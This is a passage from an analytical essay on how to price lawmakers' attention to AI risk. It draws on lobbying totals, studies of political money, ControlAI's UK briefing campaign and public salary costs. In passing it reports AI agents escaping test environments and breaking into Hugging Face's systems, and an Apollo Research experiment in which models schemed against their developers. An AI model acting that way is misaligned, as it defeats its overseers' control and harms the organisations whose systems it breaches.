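If money reliably bought attention and attention reliably changed policy, companies should spend far more on politics than they do. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder 2003) examines this gap for campaign contributions. Around 2000, defence companies gave roughly $10 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent over $130 billion a year on defence procurement. If another dollar in contributions brought even a few extra dollars of profit, the companies would keep giving until it no longer did. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress,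 and in about three cases out of four the effect was statistically insignificant or went the wrong way. It concludes that most giving is a form of political participation, which people do because they enjoy it or believe in the cause. If so, a funder should read a small total as a sign that an extra dollar buys little, rather than that influence is cheap.

Other research seems to show very large returns. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at an effective tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies that lobbied for the provision saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. This calculation attributes the whole tax saving to lobbying, which assumes the law would have failed without it. It also covers only a law that passed, so it leaves out money spent lobbying for provisions that failed.

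*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) covers energy companies' lobbying on federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, including proposals that failed. In Kang's model, companies for and against a policy choose how much to spend, and their spending changes the chance that it becomes law. The effect on that chance was statistically significant but very small. The average return on lobbying spending was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

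Kang's result matters for the funder because the return on lobbying depends on how much the payer has at stake. Suppose $1 million of lobbying raises a bill's chances by half a percentage point. For a company that would gain $500 million from the bill, this is worth $2.5 million, a return of 150%. The funder in the earlier example would give up $20 million of alignment research for a law requiring outside tests of advanced models. For that funder, half a point is worth $100,000, so the same lobbying would lose 90% of the money. The company's willingness to pay $1 million reflects how much it stands to gain, so it can't be used to estimate what the attention is worth to the funder.

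The best evidence that clients pay for attention rather than expertise comes from lobbyists who lose their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before, so the clients had probably been paying for access to that senator. If a lobbyist brought in $400,000 a year, access to one senator was worth about $96,000 of it. This is about the closest the research comes to a market price for a politician's attention, but converting it to an hourly price would require knowing how many hours the clients got.

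*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation decided at random whether to tell each office about the donations. Offices that were told made senior policymakers available three to four times as often. Because of the random assignment, this difference can't be explained by donors picking politicians who would have met them anyway. But the experiment didn't vary how much the donors had given, so it shows that giving increases access without showing what an hour of a policymaker's time costs.

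Getting a meeting also doesn't guarantee a change in the law. Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000. The better-funded side won only about half the time, and on around 60% of the issues policy hadn't changed after four years. They argue that existing policy already reflects the balance of power, so money that maintains the balance changes nothing. Because they found their issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, the study provides little evidence on whether money keeps an issue from coming up in the first place.

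### Whether lobbying produces attention

Dividing S by H gives a price only if the lobbying caused the hours. Suppose 100,000 of the 134,000 legislator-hours would have gone to AI without any lobbying. The $130 million would then have bought 34,000 hours at about $3,800 each, roughly four times the original price. Nobody knows how many of the hours would have gone to AI anyway, but it could easily be most of them.

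Much of the spending seems to follow attention. Lobbyists told Oprysko that many new clients weren't trying to pass or stop a particular bill, and some just wanted advance notice of what was coming. More than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists in early 2026, and if they did so because Washington was already talking about AI, their fees are a result of H. OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying on cybersecurity came after its own agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, as Infobae notes. Politicians had reason to pay attention to the break-in without being lobbied. Election money may work the same way. In The Straits Times' *US midterms*, the Republican lobbyist Sam Geduldig says that "money flows to where the power is perceived to be".

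Attention can also rise a lot while spending stays flat. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). By then, members of both parties were floating AI proposals in response to the cyber incidents. A price based on Meta's spending would have fallen over that year even if no advocate had found it easier to get a meeting.

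Some lobbying aims to reduce attention. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026, and attributes this to the industry's access. If that is right, part of the industry's money went towards preventing legislator-hours. Successful lobbying of this kind raises S and lowers H, so the method would record attention as becoming more expensive, even though the companies were paying to avoid it.

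Lobbyists may also spend their time helping lawmakers who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from the observation that lobbyists mostly talk to allies, which would be odd if their job were to change minds. In their model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of time and staff between issues. The lobbyist supplies information, drafting and political intelligence on one issue, which lets the legislator do more on it without doing less on others, and leaves the legislator's opinions unchanged.

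This is a problem for the legislator-hour as a unit. Suppose an aide who favours an AI testing bill spends four hours a week on it, and an advocate adds six hours of research and drafting that the aide would never have done. The bill now gets ten hours of work, but the aide still spends four, or perhaps three if the help frees up time for other bills. Recorded attention has stayed the same or fallen while the bill's prospects have improved. A funder who judged the advocate by legislator-hours gained would stop funding work that may be very valuable.

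Most of the spending has aims other than AI risk. In Oprysko's account, Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, spent the second most on outside firms, after Microsoft, at $610,000 in one quarter. Anthropic's filings cover Defense Department procurement and funding for an Energy Department programme as well as safety standards, and OpenAI lobbied on copyright. Because a filing gives a single total for all the issues it lists, the dollars spent on AI risk can't be separated from the rest. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), a filing also doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a given provision, or whether it got the outcome it wanted.

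### Lobbying totals as a measure of the opposition

A better use for the totals is to show how large the opposing effort is. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress, and an advocate with a dozen colleagues is right to want to know that.

People usually express the opposing effort as a ratio. With $130 million on one side and $310,000 on the other, the industry outspends safety advocates by about 420 to 1, and it is natural to conclude that the next dollar of advocacy must do a great deal of good. That doesn't follow. In a simple model that economists use for contests, a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of the spending:

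p = x / (x + y)

Let x be what supporters spend and y what opponents spend. Suppose supporters already spend $1 million and opponents $10 million. Another $1 million from the funder raises the bill's chance of passing from 9.1% to 16.7%, a gain of 7.6 points. If the funder would give up $20 million of research for the law, that gain is worth $1.5 million, so advocacy is a better use of the $1 million than research. If opponents spend $130 million, the same $1 million raises the chance from 0.76% to 1.52%, which is worth only $150,000, so research is the better use. When supporters are far behind, each extra dollar they spend raises the bill's chance by about 1/y, so advocacy becomes less attractive as opponents spend more.

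The result then depends on y, and the choice of filings matters as much here as it did for the price. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent at an annual rate of about $9.5 million on lobbying, across all subjects. A funder who counts only their spending will favour advocacy, but one who counts all $130 million will favour research. For a particular bill, instead of using either total, a funder would need to find the companies that lobbied on it and work out from their public positions which ones opposed it.

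The contest model may also exaggerate the effect of money. If the better-funded side wins only about half the time, as Baumgartner and colleagues found, being outspent is less of a handicap than the formula implies, and the benefit of catching up is smaller too. But the formula also treats a dollar spent for a bill and a dollar spent against it as equally powerful. In Congress the opposing dollar is more powerful, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, while opponents need to stop it only once. NDTV Profit quotes Leading the Future's spokesman pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A funder backing a bill should probably count each opposing dollar as more than a dollar, though the research above doesn't show how much more.

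The imbalance is also much smaller in elections, where Public First reports spending about $9 million more than the minimum figure given for Leading the Future. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that favours AI regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is a fair description of much of the lobbying, but not of election spending.

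Opponents' spending, y, also changes in response to the funder's. If supporters double their spending to $2 million and opponents respond by doubling theirs to $20 million, the bill's chance of passing is still 9.1%. Opponents' spending can also provoke a backlash. Leading the Future's part in defeating Bores mobilised AI safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit, and OpenAI's president dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after employees objected.

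## Using advocacy campaigns to work out the cost of reaching a lawmaker

Some advocacy campaigns record which lawmakers they met and who then took a public position, so a funder can divide a campaign's cost by its results. Lobbying totals can't give a reliable price for attention, partly because nobody records how many hours lobbyists get with lawmakers. The best-documented advocacy campaign on AI risk is the UK campaign of ControlAI, a London non-profit that works to prevent the development of superintelligence.

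### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI's advisers ask parliamentarians for a meeting, brief them on the risk of human extinction from AI, and invite them to sign a statement. Signatories agree that experts regard extinction risk from AI as a global priority, that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and that the UK should regulate the most powerful systems by law.

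lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight others, report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, divided almost equally between members of Parliament (MPs) and members of the House of Lords (peers), and 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings and won over about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported it beforehand. It had 9 to 15 staff, of whom about three worked on the UK's parliamentarians.

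Three advisers working for sixteen months make four adviser-years, so the campaign gained about 31 signatories per adviser-year. If all 9 to 15 staff count, the campaign used 12 to 20 staff-years and gained 6 to 10 signatories per staff-year.

Neither denominator is right. Counting only the advisers leaves out the managers and the people who ran the mailing list. The list's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails and, by lgonza's estimate, brought in 5 to 10 of the signatures. Counting everyone includes staff who worked on other countries, or on press coverage and videos for the general public, but leaves out what they achieved. ControlAI had about one person each in Canada and Germany and 1.2 in the United States. If the remaining staff supported each country in proportion to its advisers, the UK campaign used 6 to 10 staff-years and gained 13 to 22 signatories per staff-year. This assumes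 that staffing abroad was constant throughout, although the work there was more recent.

The start date is also uncertain. ControlAI counts its parliamentary briefings from September 2024 rather than December in its *(UK) Policy Advisor* advert. Twenty months of work by three advisers would be five adviser-years, or 25 signatories per adviser-year.

The meetings don't account for all the signatures. Even if all 160 were with politicians who had not yet supported the campaign, a 48.5% success rate would give about 78 signatories. About 47 others must have signed by email or before their meeting, and the cost of getting their signatures is hard to separate from the cost of the briefings.

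### The cost in dollars

ControlAI offers its UK advisers £60,000 to £80,000 a year and a pension contribution of up to 5%. An adviser paid £70,000 would cost about £83,000, or $112,000 at an assumed $1.35 to the pound. That includes the full pension contribution and the employer's payroll tax (15% of pay above £5,000), but not rent, travel or management.

Converting meetings into legislator-hours requires knowing how long the meetings lasted. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) describes 45-minute briefings, most led by two people from ControlAI. At that length, 160 meetings took 120 hours of parliamentarians' time, or 30 legislator-hours per adviser-year. The advisers spent about 240 of their 8,000 working hours in briefings, or 3%. The rest of the cost covers finding people, chasing replies, preparing material and following up.

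| Staff counted | Staff-years | Signatories per staff-year | Cost per signatory | Cost per legislator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three UK advisers | 4 | 31 | $3,600 | $3,700 |
| Advisers and a UK share of other staff | 6–10 | 13–22 | $5,200–$8,700 | $5,400–$9,000 |
| All staff | 12–20 | 6–10 | $10,800–$17,900 | $11,200–$18,700 |

The table uses an adviser's pay for every member of staff, and its dollar figures would all nearly triple at Forethought's cost of $320,000 per person. But the legislator-hour includes aides' time, so one aide sitting in on every briefing would halve the cost per hour. The legislator-hour also covers only national legislators, and without the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures, an adviser-year produced 23 signatories instead of 31.

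Even the lowest figure in the table, $3,700, is about three times the $1,200 the funder assumed for one more legislator-hour. At that price, the $1 million would buy about 270 hours instead of 830. In the earlier example, an hour did as much good as $200 or $2,000 of research, depending on how much the hearing raised the chance of a testing law. Both amounts are below $3,700, so research would be the better use of the money in either case.

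But the 120 hours include only the briefings. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords, and the hours that peers spent preparing for them and speaking in them were legislator-hours too. If 20 peers gave three hours to each debate, that would add another 120 hours and halve the cost per hour. ControlAI would presumably say that it holds the briefings to bring about such debates.

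### Eight other campaigns

lgonza's comparison covers eight British campaigns, and six of them recruited parliamentarians. The last column below divides their recruits by the staff-years they spent on Parliament.

| Campaign | What parliamentarians did | Recruits | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Recruits per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 3 | 31 |
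| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policy | 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
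| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

Two other campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign persuaded 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters.

lgonza concludes that direct briefings won more endorsements per member of staff than other methods, including Zero Hour's reliance on pressure from constituents. The staffing figures don't support that. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, which puts it anywhere from well below ControlAI to well above it. It also had some 75,000 registered supporters, whose unpaid time appears nowhere in the calculation.

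ControlAI compares better on speed. It gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, twice as many as Zero Hour, and its request was newer and harder to agree to than most of the others. An MP gives up almost nothing by joining a caucus, and a YouGov poll had found 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began campaigning for one. When ControlAI started, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu.

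The two people who made the comparison disclose an interest in the result. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The campaign figures come from ControlAI's own report, its website and conversations with its staff. The eight comparators were all well known and relatively successful, which makes ControlAI's speed more impressive. But the list includes no failures, so a funder considering a new campaign can't learn from it how a typical one does.

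The ranking is also a poor guide to which campaign achieved most. The Big Ask scores 6 to 12 recruits per staff-year, well below ControlAI, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. At $112,000 per staff-year, its parliamentary staff would have cost between $4 million and $8 million, which a funder willing to give up $20 million of research for a law would have paid. Counting all 120 to 150 Friends of the Earth staff raises the cost to between $47 million and $59 million, more than that funder would pay, though many of those staff were probably doing other work. Neither estimate includes the time of the more than 100 organisations that joined the coalition or the roughly 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs.

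### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's newer campaigns reach lawmakers more cheaply. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. With 45-minute meetings, that is 100 legislator-hours a year. If that person costs as much as a British adviser, each hour costs about $1,100, less than a third of the UK figure.

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices, also in about nine months. That is about 100 offices per staff-year. ControlAI's US advert for a *Policy Advisor* gives a salary range of $90,000 to $160,000. Assuming a salary of $125,000 plus payroll tax, and one person from each office attending for 45 minutes, a legislator-hour costs about $1,800. However, the US figure mostly counts aides' time, while the UK figure counts only parliamentarians'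 time.

Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, more than 100 of them in Canada and Germany. Subtracting those and the 18 members of Congress leaves at most about 160 in the UK, so the organisation's totals are roughly consistent with each other.

The gap between the countries probably reflects how far along each campaign was, and has little to do with how easily politicians give up their time. In the UK, ControlAI's advisers have moved on to organising debates and drafting legislation, which take staff time but add few briefings. In Canada and the US, they were mostly still introducing themselves. Dividing staff cost by briefing hours therefore makes a campaign look worse as it starts the work it was set up to do. The Canadian briefings led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, but lgonza gives no count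 of signatures in Canada or the US to compare with the UK's 125.

### Average cost and the cost of the next signature

ControlAI's average cost per signatory is $3,600, counting only the cost of the advisers. A funder deciding whether to give more needs to know the cost of the next signatory, which is higher than the average if the easiest recruits came first. They may have, because García Martínez began with parliamentarians who had an interest in AI before turning to the rest.

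How much higher depends on how many parliamentarians would ever sign. Call that number W. Suppose the advisers approach people without knowing who is willing, so that each hour of work yields signatures in proportion to the willing people who haven't yet signed. After n signatures,

cost of the next signature = average cost so far × n / [(W − n) × ln(W / (W − n))]

With n = 125 signatures, the next one costs about $3,800 if all 1,400 or so UK parliamentarians are willing to sign, $4,800 if 300 are, and $10,000 if only 150 are. Nobody knows W, the number willing, but it is clearly smaller than 1,400, since at $3,600 each every parliamentarian's signature would cost about $5 million in total, a tenth of ControlAI's $50 million plan. Ministers, for instance, can't easily sign a statement that goes further than government policy.

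So far, the evidence suggests that returns have risen. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. For the average over all 160 meetings to reach 48.5%, around 60% of the later ones must have succeeded. Some of the later signatures may have come from people briefed earlier, which would exaggerate the improvement. Otherwise, either the briefings got better or lawmakers found it easier to sign a list that already had colleagues' names on it. A rising success rate would also fit the CeSIA essay's claim that repetition raises the value of advocacy. Returns could still fall after the first 125 signatures, and a fall would be hard to predict.

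### Signatures and votes

ControlAI hopes that lawmakers who sign will go on to make a public statement and then act in Parliament. Its briefings had led to 20 public statements on extinction risk by May 2026. In March, 11 MPs backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI models to shut down in an emergency. A majority in the House of Commons takes about 326 MPs. Later in the year the government rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. If the four adviser-years cost $448,000, the cost was $3,600 per signatory, $22,000 per public statement and $41,000 per MP behind the amendment.

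In September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had proposed the amendment, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government replied that a ban was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq expects this one to stall after its second reading on 13 November.

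A signature that costs a funder $3,600 may also last only until the signatory loses their seat or becomes a minister. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election and 49 after it. ControlAI's list should shrink less, because its signatories come from different parties and nearly half of those in Westminster are peers, who don't stand for election.

### Help that the campaign did not pay for

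ControlAI's briefings rely heavily on other people's work. García Martínez found that parliamentarians who were told that AI poses an extinction risk would ask "How so?", and that an adviser from a small organisation lacked the standing to answer convincingly. It worked better to hand them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. The advisers also brought newspaper articles, cited the International AI Safety Report, and described an experiment by Apollo Research, a technical safety group, in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions. ControlAI helped produce one of its main pieces of evidence, a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, but most of the others cost it nothing.

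A funder paying for one more adviser can ignore those costs, because the adviser can reuse the 2023 statement for free. The costs do matter to someone choosing between research and advocacy in general. Apollo's experiment was alignment research, and if it helped persuade lawmakers, research deserves some of the credit for the 125 signatures, but the unit cost is calculated as if the advisers deserved all of it. With less new research, the briefings would become outdated and each signature would cost more.

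The claim that ControlAI started with no contacts also needs qualifying. In an older version of its *(UK) Policy Advisor* advert, ControlAI says that over 60 UK lawmakers had supported its policy on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI). Some of them had probably dealt with ControlAI before the superintelligence campaign began. By July 2026, Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign's push in London (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*), and a new group copying the method would not have her help.

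News events, as well as campaigns, draw lawmakers' attention. The Sobel bill followed incidents, listed in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's in July. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, credits the resignation of an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, with alerting lawmakers around the world to the danger. Miotti runs ControlAI, and so had reason to credit its briefings instead.

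The 125 signatures came before all of these events, so the events did not lower the $3,600 cost per signatory. Signatures may come much faster in the autumn of 2026, and a cost calculated from them would be a poor guide to the cost in a quiet year. lgonza accepts that some of the 125 might have reached the same view without a briefing, but thinks ControlAI was clearly the main cause, since lawmakers elsewhere hadn't spoken out in this way. If half of them would have signed a similar statement anyway, the cost per additional signatory is $7,200, and if four-fifths would have, it is $18,000.

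### How much one conversation changes

The usual way to measure a conversation's effect is to hold it with a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who didn't have it. Nobody has done this with ControlAI's briefings, but Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have done it with voters. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations in which canvassers and voters listened to each other's personal stories without judgement shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the shift lasted at least four months. Conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect.

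A shift of 0.08 standard deviations moves about 3 in every 100 people to the other side of an evenly divided question, whereas ControlAI wins over 48 or 49 of every 100 unconverted politicians it meets. Much of that difference must come from what each figure measures. Kalla and Broockman surveyed voters weeks or months after a conversation that many hadn't asked for, and subtracted the result in a comparison group. ControlAI's politicians had agreed to a meeting, and its advisers asked them to sign a statement. There was no comparison group to show how many would have signed after only reading it.

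Suppose a briefing really changes the opinion of 3 politicians in 100. An adviser who holds 40 briefings a year then changes the opinions of about 1.2 politicians, at roughly $93,000 each, which is 26 times the cost of a signature.

An estimate of 3% is probably too pessimistic. Voters tend to have settled views on immigration, but García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and people are easier to influence on subjects they haven't thought about. Parties had not taken sides either, and García Martínez wrote in reply to a reader that a parliamentarian's background made more difference than party. Besides making arguments in the briefings, she tried to build a personal connection and draw out the other person's concerns, which is closer to the conversations that worked for the canvassers. The true effect probably lies between 3% and 48.5%,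 which leaves the cost per changed mind uncertain by a factor of 16.

A signature may be useful even from an MP who already agreed. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may stay quiet until other MPs have spoken, and ControlAI describes its aim as making the concern common knowledge. In that case the funder is paying to make MPs more willing to speak publicly, and the cost per changed mind is the wrong measure.

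### Advertising value equivalents

The public relations industry has tried to value attention at what it would cost to buy. For decades, agencies measured the press coverage they obtained for a client, looked up the price of the same amount of advertising space in the same newspapers, and reported the total as the advertising value equivalent, or AVE. If a half-page advertisement cost $20,000, a half-page article was valued at $20,000. Some agencies then multiplied the result, often by three, because readers supposedly trust articles more than advertisements.

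In 2010, delegates at a Barcelona conference held by the public relations industry's measurement body, now called the International Association for Measurement and Evaluation of Communication, agreed on seven principles. The Barcelona Principles rejected advertising value equivalents (AVEs) on the grounds that they measure the cost of media space and not the value of public relations. The 2015 and 2020 editions kept the rule. AVEs also gave misleading results in practice. A hostile article scored as highly as a friendly one, and a full-page article that mentioned the client once could count as a full-page advertisement. Agencies used list prices that few advertisers paid, and assumed that the client would have wanted to buy the advertisement.

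Most of these faults also apply to the price of a legislator-hour. A one-hour briefing counts the same whether it convinces a member of Congress to race China or to support safety tests. A hearing about many subjects can count in full towards AI risk. And a funder may be no more willing to pay the replacement cost than the client was to buy the advertisement, as in the example of the hearing.

Signatures avoid the problem of hostile coverage, since everyone who signs ControlAI's statement has agreed to the same position. The $3,600 is also money that someone spent, or would have to spend, to get a signature, whereas an AVE is the price of an advertisement that nobody bought. It is legitimate as a cost. A funder can use it to choose between ControlAI and a rival with the same aim, or as c, the cost of one more legislator-hour, to weigh against that hour's benefit.

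The industry's mistake of reporting the cost of attention as its value is easy to repeat here. ControlAI's 120 legislator-hours cost $448,000 in advisers' time, or about $3,700 each. If they are valued at that cost, the campaign breaks even, as any campaign would. Other prices give different results, even though Parliament's actions stay the same. At the $970 implied by the lobbying figures, the hours are worth $116,000 and the campaign wasted most of its money. If the lobbying price is $19,400, because only a twentieth of Congress's AI hours concern AI risk, they are worth $2.3 million, about five times what the campaign spent.

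The Barcelona Principles call for practitioners to set goals in advance and measure outcomes. A company can do that by surveying its customers before and after a publicity campaign. ControlAI's goal is a ban on superintelligence, which Parliament will either pass or not, and nobody can observe what Parliament would have done without the briefings.

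## Valuing the time of lawmakers, officials and their staff

ControlAI spent about $3,700 for each hour it got with a UK parliamentarian. The public also paid for the parliamentarians' time through salaries, offices and staff. Public pay is easier to look up than lobbying fees or campaign budgets, so a funder could also price a person's attention by what their time costs their employer.

### From hours to researcher-years

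The funder counts the hours H that lawmakers, officials and aides spend on the issue and multiplies them by hourly pay w. They then add a proportion o for overheads such as offices and pensions, and divide by the cost of a researcher-year C:

researcher-years = H × w × (1 + o) / C

The hearing in the earlier example took 40 hours of members' time and 60 hours of aides' time. A member of Congress earns $174,000. If an aide earns $80,000, both work 3,000 hours a year, and overheads add 50% to salaries, a member's hour costs $87 and an aide's costs $40, so the hearing cost $5,880. That would pay for about 37 hours of research, or just under a working week. The other measures of the same hearing ranged from $20,000 to $400,000.

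H is hard to estimate in real cases because legislatures don't record working time by subject. In November 2026 an MP asked how much the House of Commons had spent on legal advice and policy papers about the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit trade arrangements for Northern Ireland. The House could not give an estimate because its lawyers don't log time by matter and the teams that write briefings don't assign costs to policy areas, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Commission* (2026). A funder will therefore have to guess the hours spent on AI.

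### One hour a year for each proposal

The advocate who counted the researchers and advocates in US AI governance also made a similar guess in 2025, while running a group that lobbied Congress. The advocate assumed that a congressional aide works 3,000 hours a year, including overtime, and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. The technology and telecoms area has about 20 topics, from satellite launches to spam email, so AI gets 25 hours. Groups are pressing perhaps 25 proposals on AI, including subsidies for chip factories and measures against deepfake pornography. A proposal for compulsory security audits therefore gets one hour a year, and interruptions cut that to 20 or 30 minutes of actual thought.

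With one such aide in each of the 535 members' offices, Congress spends about 13,400 staff hours a year on AI. At $40 an hour, those hours cost $535,000, or 1.7 researcher-years. The 535 hours spent on a single proposal cost $21,400, or a little over three weeks of one researcher's time.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aide's hours per year | 3,000 | The advocate's guess |
| Policy areas per aide | 6 | The advocate's description of a typical aide ("five or six") |
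| Topics per area | 20 | The advocate's guess |
| Proposals per topic | 25 | The advocate's guess |
| Aides covering AI in each office | 1 | Assumption |
| Members' offices | 535 | Known |
| Aide's salary | $80,000 | Assumption |
| Overheads | 50% of salary | Assumption |
| Cost of a researcher-year | $320,000 | Forethought's plans for 2026 |

The salary matters less than the guesses about hours. Doubling the salary would raise the total to 3.3 researcher-years. An aide who covers five areas with ten topics each would spend 60 hours a year on AI, while one who covers six areas with 40 topics each would spend 12.5. The equal split between topics is probably the weakest assumption, since aides spend more time on whatever is in the news, and AI was in the news for much of 2026. The lobbying calculation assumed 134,000 hours a year, ten times the 13,400 estimated here. With the lower figure,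 the $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI work comes to about $9,700 an hour.

British figures allow a rough check without an hourly wage. Taxpayers paid £157 million for MPs' staff in 2025–26, according to HeadTopics' *MPs' Accommodation Costs Hit £13.7m as Family Salaries Surge*. In the American estimate, an aide spends 1/120 of the year on AI. The same share of £157 million is £1.3 million, or about 5.5 researcher-years. This is probably too high, because MPs' staff spend much of their time on constituents' individual problems.

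Either way, a legislature's attention to AI works out to be worth a handful of researchers. Companies that hired lobbying firms evidently valued it more, since they paid about 240 times what the 13,400 hours cost the public. ControlAI paid about $1,800 for each hour with a congressional office, an hour that cost the public $40.

The total also doesn't show how the hours are distributed. Half an hour is enough for an aide with a computer science degree to assess a proposal, but the advocate doubts that it is enough for a typical aide, who may give up halfway through. If every office spends half an hour on the audit proposal, the total is about 270 hours, and perhaps no one understands the proposal. If 20 offices spend 13 hours each, the total is about the same, but the proposal might find a sponsor. A 45-minute briefing would use up most of the hour that an office has for a proposal, so a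 campaign like ControlAI's can strongly influence which aides get past the halfway point.

### The official cost of a parliamentary question

The British government estimates what it spends answering written questions from MPs and peers to ministers, which officials draft replies to. The Procedure Committee (2026), a group of MPs that reviews how the Commons works, heard that an answer costs £219 on average. Departments answered 80,810 questions in 2025, for £17.7 million. At $1.35 to the pound, an answer costs about $300, and the year's answers cost as much as 75 researcher-years. If a campaign led MPs to ask 100 questions about AI risk, answering them would cost about $30,000, or a tenth of a researcher-year.

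The figure of £219 is uncertain. In 2012 the government put the cost at £164, based on a costing exercise from 1991. In July 2026 it adjusted that to £230 for changes in wages and prices, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Leader of the House of Commons* (2026), and by September the figure was £219. Adjusting for wages and prices is accurate only if an answer still takes as much work as it did in 1991, which is doubtful now that officials can search old answers on a computer. The government has promised a fuller costing exercise. Information on these costs is scarce, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing, which gives an average of £112 for the Welsh government between 2022 and 2024, about half the British figure.

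Ministers can also decline to answer when the work would cost more than £850. This limit is 140% of the £600 limit for freedom-of-information requests, rounded to the nearest £50 (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). The £600 limit has applied to central government since 2004 (Parallel Parliament, *Freedom of Information and Written Questions*, 2025). Officials cost the work at a flat £25 an hour and count only the policy team's time, leaving out ministers, their advisers and the staff who process questions (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2025). The limit therefore allows 34 hours of the policy team's work. Because the government derived it from a rule about a different kind of request, it doesn't show the most that an answer can be worth.

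The £25 rate also looks low. On the earlier assumptions, a ControlAI adviser costs about £41 an hour. The average answer would take nearly nine hours at £25 an hour and about five at £41, so H is uncertain by a factor of almost two even with the official figures.

Valuing attention by the cost of answering parliamentary questions would imply that the MPs who ask the most do the most good. *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (Self, 2026) reports that MPs submitted almost 6,500 questions over the summer recess of 2026, more than half of them from seven MPs. Answering those seven MPs' questions took at least £700,000 of official work, about the cost of three researcher-years. The Procedure Committee was concerned that people already use the number of questions to measure how active an MP is, and that some questions ask for routine research that an MP's own staff could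 do. An advocacy group that reported its results in hours of officials' time would have the same incentive to generate questions.

### Records of meetings

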